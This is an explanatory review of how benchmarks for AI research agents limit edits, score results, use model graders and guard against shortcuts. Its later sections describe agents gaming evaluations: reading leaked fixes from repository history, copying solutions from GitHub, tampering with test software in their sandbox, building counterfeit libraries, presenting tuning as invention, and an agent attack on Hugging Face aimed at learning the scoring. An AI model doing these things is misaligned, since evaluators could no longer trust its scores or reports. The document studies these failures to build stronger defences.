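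These settings also help explain why a method fails. Two use the same network with different datasets, and two use the same dataset with different networks. If a method works in one setting of a pair and fails in the other, the designers know whether the dataset or the network made the difference. Many other MLS-Bench tasks change the dataset and the network together, so they can show that a method fails to generalise but not why.

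Hiding a setting from the agent also helps. Lyu and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly varies code and selects among the versions, for up to 160 model calls per task, with two of the three settings visible. Scores held steady or rose in the visible settings but fell in the hidden one. Ordinary MLS-Bench runs didn't show this pattern. For most models, the gap between the usual settings and one chosen to be unlike them shrank from the first attempt to the final one. Three test runs probably give an agent little chance to overfit.

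Benchmarks need to control for scale separately because some methods help small models but not large ones. Several image-generation tasks use small, medium and large versions of one network. The language-model pretraining tasks test a single 345-million-parameter model on different kinds of text and questions, so they provide weaker evidence that a method will still help larger models.

### Whether agents invent or tune

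In 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested five models on all 140 tasks. On each measure, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average less than 50 because no single baseline is the best on every measure.

| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Best human method | | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
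| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

Newer models have replaced all five. Even among these older models, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human methods on average in two of the twelve research areas (robotics and optimization), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in three.

Lyu and colleagues compared two prompts on four tasks and conclude that agents find tuning easier than inventing methods. The standard prompt asks for a new algorithm and rules out mere tuning, while the alternative asks for the best engineering result. Three of the models scored higher with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds of revision, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with either. The finding therefore applies to the weaker models and rests on only four tasks. Part of the difference may also arise because the standard prompt forbids some easy gains.

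The experts' reviews of the submissions are better evidence. The experts found that agents mostly recombined parts of the baselines and presented the result as new. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to search for better settings and call this a new method, and even Claude Opus 4.6 favoured careful tuning. In a separate analysis, agents whose code resembled strong baselines tended to score higher, most clearly for the three lowest-scoring models.

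Limiting edits shows which component produced a gain. But someone still has to read the code to judge whether the agent tuned an existing method or invented a new one, because it can do either within the code it is allowed to edit.

### Read-only files and fixed commands

*FML-bench* uses similar controls but usually applies them to whole files. The designers list the files that the agent may edit. The May 2026 version has 18 tasks in ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. Each task starts from an established baseline in a public repository, and a validation run takes at most 40 minutes on one GPU. After 100 runs, the program selects the version with the best validation score and tests it once on data the agent has never seen.

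Testing only once matters because an agent that tests many versions can also raise its best score by luck. Suppose an agent makes 100 versions of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest measured score will be about 81.3% on average. The February 2026 version of *FML-bench* was open to this problem because it reported each agent's best test score.

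The February version also gave the agent a list of training and evaluation commands. The agent had to run them in order, exactly as written, and fix any failure by editing the code. This prevents an agent from training for more epochs by changing a command-line option. It offers less protection if the agent can edit the file that reads the option, because the agent can then change what the option does. Several tasks also included written instructions to keep comparisons fair. In one, the agent could alter the network if its parameter count and number of calculations stayed comparable to the baseline's.

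Two of the February results show that read-only evaluation code is not enough on its own. One task uses ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. The baseline scored 22.54% on test data where the clue no longer held, and two agents running on different models both scored 50.36%. The dataset has only two classes, so guessing would score about the same. The identical scores suggest that both trained models may have given every image the same label. The instruction asked agents to maintain accuracy on data like the training set, and enforcing this would have ruled out such a solution.

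The other result comes from a privacy task, in which an attacker tries to tell which images a model was trained on. The attack's AUC score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Agents were instructed to bring it close to 0.5, but lower scores ranked higher in the results table, so an agent that reached 0.175 came first. An attacker could reverse every guess against that agent's model and score 0.825, slightly more than the 0.811 scored against the original model. In the May version, a run is invalid if it breaks a task-specific constraint, which could catch faults like these if the designers define the right constraints.

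#### Comparing agents fairly

Edit limits can also distort comparisons between agents. In February, the designers protected the evaluation files differently for each agent. They restored the files before every evaluation of The AI Scientist and removed Claude Code's write access to them. AIDE needed no extra protection because it could edit only one file. But AIDE sometimes wrote new components that the rest of the program never used, and on two tasks it never improved on the baseline. The designers suggest that the single-file limit may have been the cause. If so, the scores would partly reflect how much code each agent could edit.

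The May version gives all six agents the same code editor, the same program for running experiments and the same model, GPT-5.4, so the agents differ only in how they choose what to try next. The simplest one, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it improves the validation score. Its average normalised improvement was 0.192, compared with 0.193 for The AI Scientist v2, which uses a much more complex search.

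The February results suggested that agents do better when they try more varied ideas. In the May results, the number of distinct kinds of solution had no significant link with performance. The tasks, agents and measures had also changed, so better controls may not be the only reason for the difference.

### The case for open repositories

Moukpe and colleagues put few limits on editing in DeltaML-Bench. The agent receives a paper, its repository, a dataset and the published score, and may change the model, the training procedure or the way it evaluates its work. The scoring script runs an evaluation function from the agent's solution. The researchers look for cheating afterwards, and in one configuration they flagged nearly half of the runs.

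In this design, it can be hard to tell where a gain came from, even when the checks find nothing wrong. GPT-5, in a scaffold called ARG, improved a news summarisation baseline by an average of 94.9% across two 12-hour runs. The baseline's ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, was 27.4, so the agent's must have averaged about 53. Strong systems have generally scored in the 40s on this dataset, even with whichever of the two common versions of ROUGE-L gives higher scores. The versions can differ by ten points or more for the same summaries. The agent may have built an excellent summariser, but it may also have measured the summaries differently or used easier articles for the test. Such results have a large effect on the benchmark's averages, because the five tasks with the largest gains supplied between 58% and 98% of the total improvement, depending on the configuration.

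Letting an agent edit the whole repository has advantages. It tests whether the agent can find the code worth changing, which researchers usually have to do themselves. It also allows good methods that require changes outside the code that earlier methods modified. In the adversarial training task, where edits are restricted, an agent might find that a different learning-rate schedule helps more than any new loss, but it could not submit that change.

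The agents tested so far have made poor use of extra freedom. When Lyu and colleagues widened the editable scope, agents often changed unrelated code and their scores fell. In another experiment, on five pretraining tasks, the team replaced two of the three full-size test runs with an equal computing budget, which agents could divide among up to 20 smaller or shorter runs, as researchers often do. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse despite using a lot of compute. However, a benchmark that never allows this freedom would not show when agents learn to use it well.

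Locked code is therefore better for testing whether an agent can improve a particular component, and open code for testing whether it can improve a whole system. Designers of open tasks can still partly attribute an improvement afterwards by scoring the agent's model with the original evaluation code and giving the baseline the same training time and model size. They can also remove the agent's changes one at a time. With five changes, this takes five extra runs, or 25 GPU-hours if each run takes five hours on one GPU.

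Testing without one change at a time can give misleading results when the changes depend on each other. If a new loss works only with a lower learning rate, leaving out either one will seem to remove the whole gain. Testing every combination of five changes would take 32 runs, but the designers need to do this only for submissions that beat the baseline.

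## Scoring tasks that have several criteria or no single right answer

A pass range is enough to score an experiment that produces one number. Many research tasks also require a sensible design, working code and a conclusion that follows from the results. An agent can get some of these right and others wrong, so benchmark designers must decide how much credit a partly correct experiment deserves.

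### Grading an experiment in stages

EXP-Bench, the set of 461 tasks that Kon and colleagues extracted from conference papers, divides each task into about 28 small requirements. Grading has five steps:

1. A language model (o3-mini) checks the agent's log for signs that it opened the paper, switched to another version of the repository or made up data.
2. The model compares the agent's experimental design with the reference and calculates the share of requirements it meets.
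3. It does the same for the code.
4. It checks the agent's written conclusion.
5. A program runs the agent's code in a clean container to see whether it works and produces the expected outputs.

These are the 2025 results for the two best agents, both in the OpenHands scaffold:

| | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% | 16.0% |
| Implementation | 20.3% | 35.0% |
| Execution | 15.0% | 33.2% |
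| Conclusion | 21.0% | 13.4% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| All four correct | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Attempts whose code the graders ran | 420 | 235 |

The last row limits what can be concluded from the others. Running code is slow, so Kon and colleagues ran only some of the attempts, and they left out any that had failed the log check. The success rates of 0.5% and 0.4% are consistent with two successes in 420 attempts and one in 235, which are far too few to rank the agents. The ranking is also less reliable because o3-mini both graded the attempts and came first.

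An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 28 requirements would meet all of them only 5% of the time. The 2025 agents were much weaker, so a success rate near zero was to be expected.

The separate scores, on the other hand, can be too generous. OpenHands agents often wrote plausible answers without running the experiment and still earned credit for design and implementation. One agent concluded that a technique improved a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, but it had not properly compared the result with the same compressed model without the technique. A placeholder program can also run without errors. Among the attempts that the graders ran, the average score was 20.6% with only the log check. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% after adding implementation, and to 0.2% after adding execution.

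Kon and colleagues also argue that combined scores are more reliable because they vary less. The lower variation is partly a result of low scores. If 20% of attempts pass, the standard deviation between attempts is 40 percentage points. If 0.2% pass, it is only about 4.5 points because nearly every attempt scores zero, but relative to the average it is about ten times larger than in the first case. A combined score better measures whether an agent can complete an experiment, but the separate scores are more useful for comparing agents that almost never do.

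### Rubrics written with a paper's authors

In PaperBench, from April 2025, agents rebuild a whole paper's experiments from scratch, and Starace and colleagues grade each attempt with a tree-shaped rubric. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This splits into narrower and narrower requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. For a paper on reinforcement learning, one of these final requirements is that the code rescales a reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down.

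Two engineers drafted each rubric, which the agents never see. Colleagues then reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. This took several weeks per paper, and the team contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

Each lowest-level criterion gets a score of 0 or 1, and each requirement above it gets the weighted average of its parts' scores. The weights reflect importance rather than difficulty. Suppose a requirement has two parts, a method with weight 3 and data preparation with weight 1. An agent that prepares the data correctly and gets half the credit for the method scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%.

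The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 final criteria of three types:

| What the criterion checks | Number of criteria | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts | Grader's agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct | 3,674 | 35.4% | 72.4% | 0.72 |
| The code ran as required | 4,076 | 1.8% | 20.4% | 0.82 |
| The results match the paper | 566 | 0.7% | 8.9% | 0.94 |

The human scores cover only three papers and come from people who have a machine-learning PhD or are studying for one. The last column is about the grader, again o3-mini. For each criterion, it receives the paper, the rubric and the relevant files, or only the most relevant files if the submission is too long. Starace and colleagues compared its decisions with human grades for attempts at five papers. *F1* combines the fraction of the grader's passes that people agreed with and the fraction of people's passes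 that the grader also gave. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49 here. Overall, o3-mini scored 0.83 and disagreed with people on about one criterion in six.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total of 21.0%, the best in the main tests, therefore came almost entirely from code that looked correct to the grader. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% with a scaffold that kept it from stopping early, again mostly for code that looked correct. The grader also agreed least with people on the criteria for judging code. Partial credit is reasonable, because a score for matching results alone would have put every agent near zero and even the best human attempts below 9%. But readers can't tell much about results from a PaperBench total unless the scores for the three types of criteria appear beside it.

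The grader's main advantage is its price. It costs about $66 per submission, while a person needs about 12 hours, or $1,200 at $100 an hour. Its mistakes will partly cancel out over hundreds of criteria if it is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, but not if it consistently errs in one direction.

### How far to trust a model as the grader

PaperBench's F1 of 0.83 looks better when you consider that experts also disagree with each other. In the later *PRBench* (2025), which has rubrics for professional reasoning, two experts agreed at an F1 of 0.81, and the better model graders agreed with the experts at 0.80. The two benchmarks' tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that model graders shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with experts.

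Model graders agree with people more when the criteria are simple. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the two agreed at 0.72 to 0.76 on pass-or-fail criteria, but about 20 points lower when they could also give partial credit. A designer who wants partial credit should probably split a criterion into two pass-or-fail ones.

A detailed rubric can matter more than a powerful grader. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap models gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less with each other. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. This is encouraging for research tasks with a reference solution, but less so for open-ended tasks, which have none.

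Agreement among model graders is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics increased model graders' agreement with each other but not with people. Designers still need some human grades to check the models' accuracy.

Changing the grader can shift every score. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family ranked the agents identically but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a second grader from the same company gave scores 1.2 to 6.7 points higher, and the top three models kept their order. A ranking may therefore stay the same when the grader changes, but a fixed pass mark will no longer represent the same standard, and scores from before and after the change will not be comparable.

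Designers can detect a very poor grader with little effort by testing it on submissions whose quality they already know. *Benchmark Factory* did this on 142 coding tasks. The grader passed the developers' own patches every time and never passed a patch that added only a comment, a patch for another task or meaningless padding. It passed between 8% and 28% of patches that contained only half of the changed files. Some of those partial patches may have been good enough, so designers should read a few before concluding that the grader is wrong.

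Even a good model grader should not replace running the code. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a model had 32 attempts at each problem and was counted as successful if a model grader approved any of them. Its success rate fell by only 2.7 points between two runs, to 94%, although about two-thirds of its answers in the second run were not valid code. Allowing 32 attempts helps keep the score high, since one valid answer may be enough, but the grader also approved many answers that could not run.

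### Putting unlike tasks on one scale

When an agent's task is to beat a baseline, the benchmark can measure the result directly and doesn't need a model to grade it. Averaging results across tasks is difficult, because one may be an accuracy and another an error in physical units.

Moukpe and colleagues use the percentage gain over the published baseline in DeltaML-Bench. For a measure where higher is better, the score is

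100 × (agent − baseline) / baseline

For an error, where lower is better, the numerator is baseline − agent. Any result worse than the baseline scores 0. The formula is easy to understand, but it treats accuracies and errors very differently, as two of the benchmark's tasks show:

| | Wireless sensing (WiGesture) | Molecular properties (ZINC) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy | Mean absolute error |
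| Baseline | 93.94% | 0.065 |
| Highest possible score | 6.45% | 100% |
| Score for halving the error | 3.2% | 50% |

Perfect accuracy on WiGesture scores lower than a 7% reduction in error on the second task. If the designers had expressed the WiGesture baseline as an error rate of 6.06%, halving that error would also score 50%. Converting accuracies to error rates would make the benchmark fairer, although a small gain in accuracy on a nearly solved task would then raise the score a lot.

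Setting losses to zero also lets chance variation raise the average score. Suppose an agent resubmits the baseline unchanged, and its result varies by chance around the published value with a standard deviation of 1%. It will get a positive score about half the time, and its average will be about 0.4% instead of zero. Designers can prevent this by requiring a minimum gain larger than the usual variation between runs.

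An agent's success rate can also rise while its average gain falls slightly. GPT-5 in the ARG scaffold beat the baseline in 33.9% of its six-hour runs and 49.0% of its 12-hour runs, but its average gain fell from 10.3% to 10.1%. A few very large gains dominate the average, so the success rate is probably the better measure of how often an agent makes progress.

#### Scoring against several baselines

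In MLS-Bench, where the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 50 out of 100, Lyu and colleagues first calculate the score on a scale from 0 to 1. For a measure with no upper limit, the formula is

score = 2 / (1 + *e*^(−(*x* − *w*)/*λ*)) − 1, with *λ* = (*b* − *w*) / ln 3

Here *x* is the agent's result, *w* is the worst baseline's and *b* is the best baseline's. For example, the worst baseline might reach 70, the best 80 and the agent 85.

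1. The range between the baselines is 10, so *λ* = 10 / 1.0986 = 9.10.
2. The agent is 15 above the worst baseline, and 15 / 9.10 = 1.648.
3. *e* to the power −1.648 is 0.192.
4. The score is 2 / 1.192 − 1, or about 0.68.

Each further gain adds less to the score. An agent that reached 90 would score 0.80, and no result can score more than 1. This prevents a single exceptional result from dominating the average, which can happen in DeltaML-Bench.

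If the measure has a known limit, such as 100% for accuracy, Lyu and colleagues use a different curve:

score = ((*x* − *w*) / (limit − *w*))^*γ*

*γ* is chosen so that the best baseline still scores 0.5. With the same baselines and a limit of 100, *γ* is 0.631 and the agent scores 0.65.

The weakness of both formulas is that the score depends on which baselines the designers include. If they added a poor method that reached only 50, the score for the agent that reached 85 would fall from 0.68 to 0.57 on the first formula, though neither the agent nor the best method had changed. The score for an agent that reached 75, below the best method, would rise from 0.27 to 0.43. Designers should choose the final set of baselines before testing any agent and avoid including a very weak one just to lengthen the list.

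*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 20 tasks from published machine-learning papers. It uses a similar scale, where the weakest valid solution gets 0 and the best published human result gets 1. If the weakest solution comes from the agents under test, adding a weaker agent could raise the other agents' scores. The paper also reports how often each agent submits a valid solution, so that an agent that rarely finishes doesn't look good based on the few tasks it completes.

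#### Combining several settings

Within each MLS-Bench setting, such as one dataset, Lyu and colleagues take a weighted average of the measures. Across settings they use the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the scores together and takes the root (the cube root for three settings):

| | Three settings | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
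| Method B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Method A has the higher ordinary average even though it almost fails in one setting, while method B has the higher geometric mean. The geometric mean also gives any method that scores zero in one setting a zero for the whole task. This makes it suitable for a benchmark of methods that are supposed to work generally.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to small differences between low scores. If a method scores 0.5 in two of three settings, raising its third score from 0.01 to 0.04 lifts the task score from 0.14 to 0.22. The same 0.03 increase from 0.50 lifts the task score by only 0.01. Chance variation in a method's worst setting can therefore decide its rank, so designers should run extra seeds in that setting.

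### Beating the reference on every measure

A combined score lets an agent offset a loss on one measure with a gain on another. *FrontierCS 2* reports such a score but counts a run as a pass only if it meets the threshold for every measure on every hidden test. Most runs with a higher combined score than the authors' code still failed.

One of its tasks, KV Compaction, is about shrinking the stored data that a language model keeps while it answers questions about an article. For each article, the combined score is

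share of correct answers × (0.75 + 0.25 × *e*), with *e* = 0.5 + log₁₀(*r*) / 6

Here *r* is how many times faster the agent's version is than the reference, and *e* stays between 0 and 1. Larger stored data also lowers *e*, but this invented example ignores that. Suppose the reference answers 80% of the questions correctly. Its *r* is 1, so it scores 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.700. An agent's version is ten times faster but answers only 78% correctly, and it scores 0.78 × 0.917 = 0.715. The agent's version scores higher despite being less accurate, so someone who needed the original accuracy could not use it as a replacement.

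Conversely, some runs passed with a combined score no higher than the reference's. The thresholds can allow small losses, such as 0.25 decibels of image accuracy in the SVG-EAR task. Each task's score also has its own scale.

Pass/fail scoring also doesn't measure how good a solution is. Most agents passed QuarterPIR, a task about looking up a database entry without revealing which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced part of each reply with two checksums, which reduced the data sent far more than any other passing solution did. But it got the same pass, and GPT-6.1 Sol had a slightly higher combined score even though it reduced the data much less. The designers noticed the checksum method only when they read the code.

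*FrontierCS 2* also compares agents with a capability index, a statistical model that places agents and tasks on one scale. The model uses the measures each run won and the gap between the run's combined score and the reference's, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. The uncertainty is large, so the index separates only agents that are far apart.

### Tasks without a reference answer

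Benchmark designers can write down what a good answer must contain even when nobody has done the research yet. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions that a successful follow-up must meet. One of the 15 projects is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate. An AI agent drafted the instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents being tested see all the conditions in advance, unlike those in PaperBench.

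GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and a criterion passed only if at least three of the four gradings agreed that it did. A submission was valid only if it passed every criterion in three categories: honesty, completeness and whether the work was good enough for the scientist. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents was valid, but the best agent, which also ran on GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 83.6% of the criteria specific to each project.

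A pass mark of 90% is more informative. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra met the scientist's success conditions on four of 15 projects. The strict result also combines very different kinds of failure. Graders found missing or inadequate files and records, such as a plan the agent should have written before its tests, in 128 submissions, but found missed scientific targets in only 83. Records matter for trusting the results, but readers will want to know which kind of failure kept a submission from passing.

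#### Grading by the original authors

Fixed scoring conditions can miss a good answer that nobody expected. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, which took their research questions from two unpublished papers, human experts instead judge the paper that the agent writes. The original authors write the question without hinting at promising approaches, help set the budget, and review the agent's paper on a conference-style form. They score its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

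This has advantages over sending the agent's paper to a conference. The reviewers have spent months on the same question, whereas conference reviewers may have only a few hours and little knowledge of the topic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

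There are only two papers because this kind of evaluation is slow and expensive. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time, and each review took experts days. By comparison, the automatic grader in *Into the Unknown* needed about 63 hours for all 135 submissions, or 28 minutes each.

The authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1. Two rejections alone are weak evidence of a low success rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper 78% of the time, they would still fail twice in a row about one time in 20. It would take 29 straight rejections to show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 10%. The reviews are stronger evidence than the number of rejections, because neither case was close and both reviewers were confident. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol used one of the same two questions, so it provides little evidence about other kinds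 of research.

Bias is harder to measure. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also chose the papers and the setup, and they disclose that some of the core team were already sceptical that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. They published the reviews and logs, except for some material on the paper that was still unpublished, so that others could check their judgement.

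Neither case shows that these reviewers would have accepted a good paper from an agent. A study could test this by giving a human team the same question and budget and having the original authors review both papers without knowing which was which. The human paper would also show whether six days is long enough for anyone to answer the question.

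## Preventing and detecting shortcuts

An agent doesn't have to run an experiment if it can find the answer somewhere else. The grader will still pass it, because the result is correct. When a task comes from a published paper, designers have at least six places to check:

| Where the answer may be | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | The authors' code | Ask for an experiment that nobody has published |
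| The web | The same code on GitHub | Close the network |
| The paper | A table of results | Remove the numbers |
| Documentation | A README that lists the expected accuracy | Hide the file |
| Leftover files | An old script, or a second copy of the code | Search for copies and delete them |
| The repository's history | An earlier or later version that contains the solution | Start a new history |

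An agent may also be able to earn a good score without producing an answer, by interfering with the program that grades it. Designers can prevent much of this by denying the agent access to the grader.

### Answers in training data and papers

Training data is the hardest source of shortcuts to deal with, because benchmark designers cannot remove what a model has already learned. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave models very little context about each task and asked them to locate the code that needed changing. They argue that the tasks themselves, and not just the popular projects they came from, had leaked into training data.

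RExBench avoids most of this problem by asking for unpublished experiments. Edwards and colleagues keep their reference solutions in private repositories on Bitbucket, a code-hosting site, rather than on GitHub, because AI developers have trained models on GitHub data, possibly including some private repositories. The team keeps the grading scripts on its own machines and asks for the agent's log with each submission to check that no person helped.

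Two of the twelve tasks have weaker protection because each takes its idea from a second published paper. The code for that idea is either not public or not written as a change to the first paper's repository. A model may have seen the idea, its results and perhaps some related code, but it would still have to fit them into an unfamiliar program. The protection of the other ten tasks will also weaken if people publish their agents' solutions and later models train on them. Keeping some tasks private helps, and *FrontierCS 2* keeps more than 100 in reserve.

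Agents in AutoExperiment must reproduce published results, so Kim and colleagues removed every numerical result from the text of the papers. This step is essential because the grader checks only the numbers that the agent reports and never reruns its code. An agent that knew the numbers could report them without writing the missing function. The experiments that Kim and colleagues shortened are somewhat better protected, because a shorter run will usually give numbers that differ from the paper's.

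*ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to replicate astrophysics papers, automates this editing. A language model copies out the paper one chunk at a time and replaces the target numbers with placeholders. A model then searches the edited paper for values that were missed. This costs less than $5 per paper. When the designers left the numbers in, some models, particularly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, tended to rely on the printed answers. Removing numbers may not be enough if the result is a simple comparison, since a sentence such as "accuracy nearly doubled" reveals most of it.

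Kon and colleagues instead use a script to remove revealing files from each EXP-Bench repository and any repositories nested inside it. They also check the agent's log for attempts to get round this by opening the paper or switching to another version of the code. The log cannot show whether a model remembers the paper's findings, which it may, because the tasks come from well-known 2024 conference papers. Designers can test for this by asking the model for the conclusion without giving it the repository or any tools. If it often answers correctly, a correct conclusion is poor evidence that an agent ran the experiment.

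### Answers in the repository's history

A repository's history is a chain of commits, which are saved sets of changes. SWE-bench gives the agent the version from just before the developers fixed a bug. In 2025, a report on the project's GitHub page showed that the agent's copy could still contain later commits, including the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same problem later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that cutting off network access does not help, because the later commits are already on the agent's machine.

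*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured how much scores fell after the later commits were gone:

| Benchmark | Model | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 points |
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 points |
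| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 points |

Several other models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed. The leak therefore distorts comparisons between models as well as raising scores, because it most helps the models that explore the history most. The exact size of the effect is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 directly opened the fixing commit in only 4.67% of tasks, so chance or less direct ways of seeing the fix must explain part of the drop in its score.

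The leak in SWE-bench-Multilingual came from an incomplete fix. The code that built the task environments removed later commits from Python projects, but for other languages it only cut the link to the online repository and left those commits in the local history. Designers should therefore check the finished environment for leaked solutions in every type of task, even if a script is supposed to remove them.

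An agent that reads a repository's history isn't necessarily being dishonest. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a security fault in a library. The bug description suggested that the code had once worked, so the agent searched the history and found the original fix. A human developer would probably have done the same. The score still doesn't measure whether the agent can repair the fault, but the mistake is in the task, which left the fix where the agent could find it.

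In research benchmarks, the answer can instead be in an earlier commit. This happens when designers delete a method from a working repository, as in AutoExperiment and *FrontierCS 2*, so removing only the later commits leaves the answer available. The safest solution is to delete the whole history and start a new one with a single commit, as the security benchmark normally does. The agent then loses some useful information, such as an old note explaining a strange setting. For an unpublished extension like those in RExBench, designers can usually keep the history because the answer was never in it.

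Copies of deleted code outside the repository's history are easy to miss. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents recovered missing code from a leftover build folder and a parallel source folder. Its developers now delete both, along with any installed copies of the project. Research code is often installed as a library, so a designer who removes a function from the repository may leave an identical one elsewhere in the container. Searching the whole container for a few distinctive lines of the deleted code would find most such copies.

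### Separating the agent from the grader

An agent with network access may find solutions online without searching the container. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two-thirds, on its own. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score on the 731 tasks.

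The original version of SWE-Bench Pro also graded each solution in the same sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass by tampering with the software that runs the tests, without editing any source code. They now save the agent's patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the task and run the tests on that copy. RExBench grades patches in much the same way.

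A few agents that could not download a library made a counterfeit version outside their patch, so their solutions passed in their own sandboxes but failed in the fresh copy. Designers can remove one reason for doing this by installing every library the task needs. Testing in a fresh copy cannot expose a counterfeit inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches for signs of one.

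*FrontierCS 2* keeps the agent and the grader apart from the start:

1. The agent's sandbox holds the repository without the paper's method. The grader has its own sandbox, with the scoring code, the authors' method and the final tests.
2. A small program called the driver links the two. The agent's sandbox has no other network connection, and the driver forwards only the agent's calls to its language model, its patches and, on some tasks, its requests to use a development GPU.
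3. During its five hours, the agent may submit a patch to the allowed files at any time.
4. The grader runs each patch on a development set of workloads, such as video clips or database queries. It returns a score and the number of workloads that met each threshold, but not the authors' score or the raw output.
5. The agent chooses one submission as final. The grader does not pick the best one for it, because choosing is part of a researcher's job.
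6. The grader tests that submission on the final set, which includes workloads that the agent has never seen. Development scores do not count towards the result.

On GPU tasks, only the grader can use the GPU used to measure speed, so programs that the agent leaves running cannot affect the timing. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software tasks, takes similar precautions. The grader rebuilds the program from its source code, runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score, and stops all the agent's processes before calculating the result. Because some of its tests are public, the designers also grade agents on altered versions, which a program that only stored the public answers would fail. Before release, the designers tested the graders with submissions meant to earn credit without doing the work.

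#### The benefits and risks of repeated feedback

Development scores let an agent find out that its code crashes on the grading machine or that a promising idea makes the program slower. Researchers get this kind of feedback all the time, and without it a benchmark would mostly test whether the agent's first attempt happened to work.

An agent may improve its score on the development workloads without improving the method, by tuning a setting to a few particular inputs or keeping whichever version happened to score well. Detailed feedback can also help an agent learn how the grader works. When METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, they found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing answer keys.

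A task based on BBQ, a circuit for scheduling network packets, shows the value of testing agents on unseen workloads. The circuit keeps track of waiting packets in a tree of counters. The agent has to make the circuit faster than the original at several tree sizes, including one larger than any the agent sees during development. Several agents moved the counters from memory into registers, small and fast storage cells inside the circuit. On the largest tree, with 4,096 priority levels, some of these designs were slower than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 also used registers and passed, so the idea itself was sound.

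The final test caught an honest design that did not generalise, and it would also catch deliberate tuning to the development workloads. Benchmark designers should therefore make the final test differ from those workloads in something that matters to the method, such as problem size. New random seeds alone would catch agents that got lucky, but probably not a design that works only on small trees.

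Some tasks don't need unseen workloads. In one *FrontierCS 2* task, the agent must recover the secret in each of 200 published examples of a cryptographic problem. Hiding the examples would gain nothing, because the grader can check directly whether a secret meets the stated conditions, and finding secrets for those examples is the whole task.

### Checking for gaming afterwards

Moukpe and colleagues rely more on inspection in DeltaML-Bench, where agents may edit almost everything. The benchmark has four layers of checks:

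1. A program scans the code for suspicious patterns, such as a fixed number where a measured result should be, placeholder code or words like "dummy" and "fake". A violation scores zero.
2. For tasks that involve training, another program looks for evidence that it took place. This includes a saved model above a minimum size, a log of enough training batches, a fall in the loss and recent file dates.
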